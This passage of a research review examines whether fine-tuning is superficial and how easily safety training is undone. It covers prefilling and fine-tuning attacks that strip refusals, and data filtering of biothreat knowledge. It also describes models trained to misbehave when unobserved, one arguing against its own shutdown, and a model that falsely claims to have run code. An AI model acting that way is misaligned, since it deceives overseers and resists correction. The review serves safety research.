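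These percentages probably make fine-tuning look more superficial than it is. At each position, the base model was given all the preceding text from the chat model's response. Once a response starts with an apology and a refusal, almost any competent model will continue the same way. One changed token near the beginning can decide whether the user gets instructions for a crime, but the average gives it the same weight as a changed "However" near the end. The differences were largest in the first few tokens, which matters for how easily someone can undo safety training.

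### Skills that keep improving

If fine-tuning only teaches style, a model's performance should stop improving after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, and found that accuracy $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

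$$P \propto D^{1/b} .$$

If $b$ were 4, for example, a developer would need sixteen times as many examples to double the accuracy. The pattern held for coding, for GSM8K (a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren) and for "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy did not plateau early over the range tested, though the pattern can't hold indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

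Raghavendra and colleagues then classified the mistakes of the Llama 3 models. The models had largely stopped making formatting errors after 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to 1,000 and beyond. So the hypothesis seems right about format but wrong, or at least incomplete, about mathematics.

They also showed that a preference test can hide this difference. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged which response was better, using the LIMA study's prompt, it chose the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

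Raghavendra and colleagues also ran an experiment on knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the multihop question asked who that artist's father was. They taught the events to the base model and to a copy they had first fine-tuned on older multihop questions.

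| Model and method | Direct questions correct | Multihop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no new facts | 8% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned copy, no new facts | 32% | 27% |
| Base, trained on the new facts | 65% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned copy, trained on the new facts | 81% | 55% |
| Base, new fact in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned copy, new fact in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

Both models learned facts that were not in their pretraining data, so knowledge does not come only from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that the earlier fine-tuning made the copy better at absorbing and using new facts, but the evidence for this is mixed. Training on the facts raised multihop accuracy by 28 points for the copy and 25 for the base model, so the copy's advantage came mostly from its higher starting point. Putting the fact in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 44 points for the copy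 and 22 for the base model.

### Measuring what has to be added

These experiments partly test different claims, because the original hypothesis didn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these terms with the length of the computer program needed to do a task, which researchers can estimate.

They define a task $T$ as a set of possible inputs with a probability for each, and a scoring function $S$ that grades outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs, weighted by their probabilities. The task complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

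$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\} .$$

Without a language model, even the shortest program that solves 90% of the word problems would presumably be very long, since it would need code to interpret English and plan calculations. If the program can read the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, and the weights don't count toward its length, the length of the shortest program is the conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task.

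A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, meaning that a program of at most $b$ bits is enough to reach performance $\delta$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but a pretrained model is adaptable to them with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. They set no threshold for "small" or "high" and plot the best score they can find at each program length.

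Nobody can compute these complexities exactly, because that would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce an answer. But the shortest program can be no longer than any program that works, so the length of a working program is an upper bound on the complexity. Measurements can provide only such upper bounds, which a better search may lower.

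Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs in three ways:

- **Data.** The program contains some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. It uses the model to compress the examples. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token it expects half the time costs 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand surprise costs about 10.
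- **Parameters.** The program contains a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, to add to the model. Each weight normally takes 16 bits.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt, such as a few worked examples or a version of URIAL, and leaves the weights alone.

The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries or the effort of finding the program. If a researcher trained on a large dataset for a week to obtain an adapter, only the adapter would count toward the length.

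They applied these methods to SmolLM3 3B and to the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, using checkpoints from before midtraining. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the larger Olmo 3 model to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the script itself. With 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, the model reached 78.4%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "use only lowercase", all three models reached their best scores with little more than 1.25 megabytes.

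Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. In this framework, the LIMA result, the URIAL result and the success of small adapters, which had looked like separate arguments for the hypothesis, all come from finding a short program in different ways.

### Does this answer the objection?

The steady improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues found is compatible with the new definition, because complexity depends on the target score. The same model can need 545 bytes to solve 72% of the problems, 151 kilobytes to solve 78%, and far more to solve 95%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not improve much on 78.4% even with their longest programs, which they take as a sign that saturating the task may require much more information.

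The number of examples also poorly measures how much information fine-tuning adds. Thousands of worked solutions may add very little if the model already predicts most of each one. Some researchers call knowledge superficial only if retraining the output layer is enough to bring it out, but this test has a similar problem. On GSM8K, retraining the output layer gives poor accuracy, but it also produces needlessly long programs for adapting the model, so its failure doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

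Without thresholds, however, the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree and is difficult to refute. A short program may also contain knowledge that pretraining didn't provide. The name of an artist takes only a few dozen bits, so teaching a model the 100 news events would count as a small adaptation even though the facts were new. The definition is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that the task be complex without the model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no way to estimate that complexity, so they have to assume it is high. That assumption is safe for word problems but much less safe for short lists of facts.

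They next compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the best accuracy they could reach on GSM8K with the smaller Olmo 3 model was 1.1%. With pretrained weights it was 67.6%, but that took a program of about 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4%. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the models' scores, and SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8%.

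The 6.2 gigabytes is probably a large overestimate. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so this program is long enough to contain a full fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that stored the compressed training data and repeated the fine-tuning should produce much the same copy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the compressed data at about 30 million bits, less than 4 megabytes.

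Other research suggests that the bounds could fall much further. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. The 26 bytes don't include the code that turns the numbers into weight changes. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap.

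The fall in complexity after post-training would look the same whether post-training made an ability from pretraining easier to access or taught it from scratch, since in either case the program no longer has to supply it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of easier access, but they also note that the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect.

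### From a short program to a safe model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call models "adapted" to a task, to avoid confusion with what AI safety researchers mean by "aligned". The distinction matters here because task complexity describes an average score on a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas the ceiling argument is about inputs that fine-tuning did not cover.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 gives a model the chance to do something seriously harmful, and that the model always does it. This lowers its average score by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the shortest program that scores 99% need not prevent the harm. If the distribution leaves out such inputs, the score doesn't depend on them at all. Developers could put more weight on dangerous cases, but they would have to anticipate them and have a reliable way to grade the model's response. This is harder than grading word problems,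 because there is usually no answer key for a model's decision about whether to deceive its developer.

Short programs may strengthen the argument's second step, that the prior determines what fine-tuning leaves open. A 545-byte program can't specify what a model should do in millions of situations, so nearly all of that must come from the pretrained weights. In the earlier example, pretraining favours the rule "be honest when the user could check" over "be honest" by 99 to 1. An efficient code based on those odds describes the favoured rule in about 6.6 fewer bits, since $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$. If the task contains only questions the user could check, both rules get the same score, and the shortest program will use the one pretraining favours.

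LIMA is a small example of safety training that transferred only partly. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues found that it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. It did about as well on 20 ordinary prompts unlike its training examples as on familiar ones. Its helpfulness therefore generalised better than its caution, though these samples are too small to give reliable rates.

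Even skill at arithmetic transfers imperfectly to altered problems. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned to write out its reasoning in a particular style, solved 67.6% of the ordinary GSM8K test problems but averaged 40.1% on five altered versions. Some of the altered versions are also harder, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole drop. The paper compares different styles of reasoning, and its main claim is that effective styles let a model learn the task with fewer trained weights. A small adaptation has little room to memorise its training examples, which should help it on new problems of the same kind but doesn't guarantee success on problems of a different kind.

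A related measure has the same limitation. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, wanted to distinguish eliciting an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. They add up how many bits the model needs to encode each training label before it trains on that label, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

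$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) .$$

$\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode label $y_i$ given input $x_i$ under the current weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits per label under the final weights $\theta^*$. Suppose a model trains on 100 examples and needs 1 bit per label until it has learned the task, then 0.1 bits. If it learns the task after 10 examples, the total is 19 bits, and subtracting $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ bits leaves an excess of 9. If it takes 50 examples, the excess is 45. A low excess together with good final performance suggests that the model needed little new information. Random labels also give an excess near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps it predict new ones.

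However, the new labels come from the same distribution as the training data, and Donoway and colleagues show that what a model learns about rare inputs adds proportionally little to the total. If a lesson saves 10 bits on an input that occurs once in 10,000 cases, it saves only 0.001 bits per case on average, so even an important lesson about a rare danger would barely change the total.

Harmful behaviours can be just as easy to bring out as useful ones. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their responses. For example, one failed to warn users of obvious dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour. Ten common attacks, such as writing the opening of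 the model's reply, drew out the behaviour from each model and its control at indistinguishable rates.

Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behaviour, without the special system prompt, and let only 5% of the weights change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than its control. The method also worked on an open Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run, a behaviour nobody had deliberately installed. Training 5% of its adapter's weights on examples of this behaviour produced 64% of the effect of training them all. Training the same share on examples of angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs produced none of the effect of full adapter training.

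This supports the idea that a behaviour is easier to bring out if the model already has it. But before the extra training, standard tests could not tell the paired models apart, although one of each pair would misbehave when it appeared that nobody was checking. A model that needs only a few bytes to become a polite assistant could also misbehave under such a condition. Nor does needing little information to bring out a behaviour prove that it came from pretraining, since Kane and colleagues had put it into their five models by fine-tuning. When they let too many of the weights change, the difference between the paired models disappeared because the controls learned the behaviour as well. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model at least these behaviours, even if it had never been seen to show them.

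## How much further training undoes safety

A short prompt can make a base model behave much like a polite assistant, so a little more training might be enough to make an assistant behave like a base model again. This matters because companies often fine-tune finished assistants on their own data, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. Researchers have measured how quickly such training weakens refusals, and how long it takes to teach a model a subject that its developers kept out of its pretraining data.

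### Safety in the first few tokens

When Lin and colleagues compared base and chat models token by token, the largest differences came at the start of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar comparison for harmful requests. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and used a version of GPT-3.5 with disabled safeguards to write a harmful answer to each. They then fed each answer, token by token, to a base model and to the chat model made from it. At every position $k$ they computed

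$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted nearly the same continuation as the base model.

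The opening words largely determined whether a response was safe. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Conversely, when they started the Llama chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens.

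The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose both factors are 0.9 in the base model. If safety training lowers the first to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model will almost never produce the answer by itself. But if something else supplies the first token, the rest still follows 90% of the time.

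Qi and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary safety training would stop at this point. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example responses that refuse from the first word, because nobody would naturally write half of a harmful answer and then decline to continue. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own responses. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, training has little chance to penalise what it would write after a harmful opening. If these explanations are right, the problem lies in gaps in the fine-tuning data, and better data should make the training deeper without any change to pretraining.

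### Training refusals that go deeper

Qi and colleagues tried this with 256 "safety recovery examples", each of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time the refusal came right after the request, and otherwise it abruptly cut off a harmful answer after 1 to 100 tokens. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B chat model on these examples. To keep the model helpful, they mixed in ordinary requests with its own earlier answers.

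| Test on the HEx-PHI requests | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence between this model and the base model also became much larger at later positions. Helpfulness changed little. The chat model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

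The first two rows of the table show the largest gains, but those tests closely resemble the new training examples. The third row, where the improvement was only about half, is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. Still, a few hundred examples were enough to change the behaviour well beyond the first few tokens.

The way developers present their data also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training curriculum with standard direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. On 200 unsafe responses, across three models, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. The gain extended beyond the opening of the responses, with average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 under the standard method to 9.0 under the staged one.

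Models also seem to have the features needed for deeper refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn partway through a response. A linear classifier applied to the model's internal state at that point could tell harmful responses from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the response grew longer. So a model can represent its own text as harmful while it continues to write it. We would expect this from the first step of the ceiling argument, but here it helps developers.

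Shallow safety therefore seems to come more from particular training recipes than from fine-tuning in general. But further training can still weaken deeper safety. Qi and colleagues found that the model they had trained for deeper safety lost less of it than the original model did when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety, though in several cases less often than it broke the original's.

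### Elasticity

Fine-tuning can remove refusals quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this kind of fragility to the amount of pretraining. They argue that language models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when trained further.

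The theory treats training as compression. A model that predicts a dataset better can encode it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets amounts to finding one code for all of them. The shortest code overall will suit the largest dataset best, because removing a few bits from each of its many examples shortens the total more than removing many bits from each example in a smaller dataset.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small dataset for further training. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is much greater than 1, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is much less than 1. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem states that

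$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor", so adding more data changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly $k$ times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the ratio of base-training to post-training tokens gives a $k$ of about 135. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring, here the alignment data, further.

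The theorem depends on several assumptions that real training may not satisfy:

- The model is the best available code for all the data combined, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice developers train on the datasets one after another, and neural networks tend to forget what they learned earlier.
- The datasets are independent. But examples of harmful answers are close to the opposite of examples of refusals, so they are not independent of the alignment data.
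- In every dataset, the probabilities of the possible responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large, with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their theory.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether performance improves or worsens as $D_3$ grows. It defines $\gamma$ so that a higher value means better compression, and the theorem states that both values rise with $D_3$, yet Ji and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of performance. The ratio of $k$ is the same either way, but the conclusion that further data damage the model's alignment depends on the direction of the change, so the experiments are more important than the proof.

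In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models and saved three checkpoints. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as resistance to leaving the pretrained behaviour. But some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable responses.

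In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (safe answers or positive film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones (unsafe answers or negative reviews). Models trained on more good examples performed better at first but worse after the bad training. Their scores dropped quickly and then levelled off. The researchers interpret this as the models quickly returning to their pretrained behaviour and then resisting going beyond it.

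This effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost their good behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as its pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues also found elasticity in a model with 72 billion weights, and in experiments that used preference training for the second stage.

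If elasticity is real, it explains what limits the durability of fine-tuning, which the Bayesian model did not. However, the experiments may show only that recent training is easy to reverse. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they switched the order, training first on negative film reviews and then on positive ones. In both cases, the second dataset directly opposed the first, so the model would have moved back past its starting point even without elasticity. The hardest result to explain this way is that models with more good training ended up worse, because one would expect extra training to leave at least some benefit.

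### Longer pretraining and sensitivity

Separate research suggests that longer pretraining makes a model easier to disturb. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on standard tests such as science questions. Its overall performance was similar to that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

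Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and explain it by models gradually becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights. They pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also did more damage to those models.

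They also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma^2$, but noise can then damage that feature, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss of the disturbed network. Here $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. If $2d\gamma^2 = 1$, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the disturbed network's loss by 9 and adds back 3, so the loss falls overall. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers it by 0.25 and adds back 0.5, so the loss rises. Once only weak features remain, further pretraining improves the undisturbed network but makes the disturbed one worse.

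A developer can limit the damage by using a lower learning rate or by penalising large changes, but the model may then learn less from fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested how well models keep general abilities after fine-tuning and did not measure refusals.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of elasticity. If more pretraining made pretrained behaviour harder to displace, fine-tuning should do less damage to what a model learned in pretraining, but OLMo-1B suffered more damage when it had been pretrained for longer. Longer pretraining may make a model respond more strongly to any later training, whether good or bad. Refusals would then disappear faster in models with more pretraining, as Ji and colleagues observed, even if those models had no particular tendency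 to return to their pretrained behaviour. A developer should also be able to restore refusals faster in those models.

### Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Training on harmless data is a better test of whether models revert to their pretrained behaviour, because it does not directly teach them to be harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary tasks and measured how often they then gave harmful responses.

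| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Llama lost much of its safety on two of the three tasks, while Gemma lost hardly any. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In their experiments, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. This variation suggests that the damage depends heavily on the model, the data and the training settings. Fine-tuning can therefore undo safety, but evidently doesn't always do so.

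The Bayesian model does not explain these losses. The rules "answer every request" and "answer every request unless it is harmful" predict the same answers to harmless requests, so harmless data should leave their odds unchanged. The explanation must lie in how gradient descent changes weights that serve several purposes.

Conflict between gradients, in which a few unusual examples happen to push the weights against safety, may worsen the damage, but refusals can collapse without it. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the examples with the most conflict, on those with the least, and on a random selection, and all three caused similar losses of safety.

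Max Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that fine-tuning may begin in a safe direction and then bend. A toy example shows how. Suppose that a model has one weight, $a$, for arithmetic and another, $s$, on which its refusals depend. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

$$L(a,s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + as .$$

At the start, the gradient with respect to $s$ is $a = 0$, so training changes only the arithmetic weight. As $a$ grows, so does the gradient with respect to $s$. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $-t^2/2$. If the loss of safety is proportional to $s^2$, it is proportional to $t^4$, so doubling the training time makes it sixteen times as large. A model may therefore seem unaffected for a while before its refusals fail, and a developer who checked only the first update would wrongly conclude that refusals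 were safe.

Max Springer and colleagues prove a general version under three main conditions. A few directions in weight space must account for nearly all of the safety skill's sensitivity to weight changes, the first fine-tuning update must barely point along them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend later updates towards them. The theorem covers only the early part of training, and the damage they call inevitable follows only when all three conditions are met. For simplicity, they also assume that the original model has learned the safety skill perfectly, though they argue that weaker conditions would be enough.

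Their experiments support part of this account. In two small chat models, sensitivity lay in a few directions. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the weight changes generally overlapped more with these directions for datasets that did more damage, with one exception. The pattern was not clear for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. Calculating the bending itself required too much computation, so the central mechanism remains untested in real models. Their overlap score is also less useful for warning developers in advance, because it uses the weight changes from a finished run.

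Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates representations of harmful content, and that safety training links them to refusals. To see how further training changes this link, they converted the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction for the first token of its response. In the original safe model, the signal for refusal grew through the later layers and ended up stronger than the signal for compliance. After further training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher.

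If training on harmless data weakens only the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored them. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase also halved the rate of harmful responses, without changing the weights. Neither result would be likely if the model had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests.

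Some of their other evidence is less convincing. When they copied internal states between the safe and damaged models, copying the final layer's state had the greatest effect on whether the model refused. But that state determines the next token almost directly, so copying it would transfer the result whichever layers were damaged. They also found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, the final layer's sensitivity rose 11.2-fold on safety examples, compared with 1.2-fold on a science quiz. They calculated sensitivity from the gradients for the refusals the model ought to give. Those gradients tend to be small when the model already predicts a refusal confidently, so sensitivity may have risen because the model had become less likely to refuse, rather than the other way around.

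Fine-tuning on harmless data can also be made safer. Qi and colleagues penalized changes to the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens of a response and weakly for later ones. After training on conversation summaries, Llama's rate of harmful responses was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and its summaries scored almost as well. When the fine-tuning data were harmful, the penalty reduced the rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method. It doesn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune without the penalty.

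### Removing knowledge from pretraining

Open-weight models need a safeguard that survives training by people who want to remove it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using unfiltered data for one and filtered data for the others. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The strongest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents used in midtraining, a later stage. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

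O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts designed as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models performed at about chance. The researchers found no general loss of ability outside biology.

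They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred. One comparison method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing. It quickly lost its effect even when the further training used only ordinary encyclopedia articles. Training on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores, presumably because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

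This is strong evidence that leaving something out of pretraining can last longer than suppressing it afterwards, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone for good. The 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training data. Stronger attacks might succeed sooner. The models were not competitive with others of their size and had no training as chat assistants.

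Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could easily answer from the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, while the models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence they tested held up against fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

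O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology through machine-written documents during midtraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing answers about biology, and that text rewritten piece by piece failed to teach a coherent set of false beliefs.

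### Missing knowledge and missing dispositions

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed as well as when they changed it, so we can't conclude from them that safety lasts if it comes from pretraining but not if it comes from fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge, while safety fine-tuning is meant to give a model a disposition, such as declining to help with a crime.

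Restoring knowledge usually takes far more information than restoring a disposition. A model that has never read about a laboratory technique cannot work out all its details from a few examples, so further training has to supply them. But a model that can already write both refusals and harmful answers only has to learn which to choose, and one choice can apply to thousands of subjects. In the Bayesian model, a handful of informative examples can overturn even a strong prior against a disposition, but so few examples could not teach a large body of unrelated facts.

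The sources of specialised knowledge are also easier to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply do not depend on precise knowledge. To keep a model from learning how people deceive one another, developers would have to remove many novels, histories, court reports and news articles. Even then, the model might infer much of what they had removed, as happened in Li and colleagues' artificial world of drugs.

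Filtering harmful text in general has had less encouraging results than filtering biology text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text before pretraining. After safety fine-tuning, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of the projects, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning either. The earlier researchers proposed that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. That is plausible for refusals, since a model can hardly decline harmful requests selectively if it can't recognise them.

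Keeping a model ignorant does not necessarily make it behave well. When the filtered models had the relevant text in the prompt, they answered the questions, because filtering had not trained them to refuse. Filtering may be enough for a model that only answers questions from memory, but it is much less useful for an agent that can search the web. It also does little to stop a model from deceiving its developer, which may require no specialised knowledge.

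To learn whether pretraining makes dispositions more durable, researchers would need to teach one model a disposition during pretraining, teach another model the same disposition afterwards, and then give both the same further training. Tice and colleagues, who reuse the *Deep Ignorance* baseline, come closer to this by adding documents about how AI systems behave. OpenAI has tested whether reinforcement learning on beneficial traits makes a finished model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

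## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could slowly learn the missing biology because they were trained on text that contained it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, usually without being shown a correct one. If there is a limit to what fine-tuning can teach a model, it should be easiest to find in reinforcement learning. Researchers have looked for it mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

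### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a problem and a program checks the answer. The program compares mathematical answers with known solutions and runs tests on code. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This lets developers score many answers without a person reading each one, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

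A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. An answer with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

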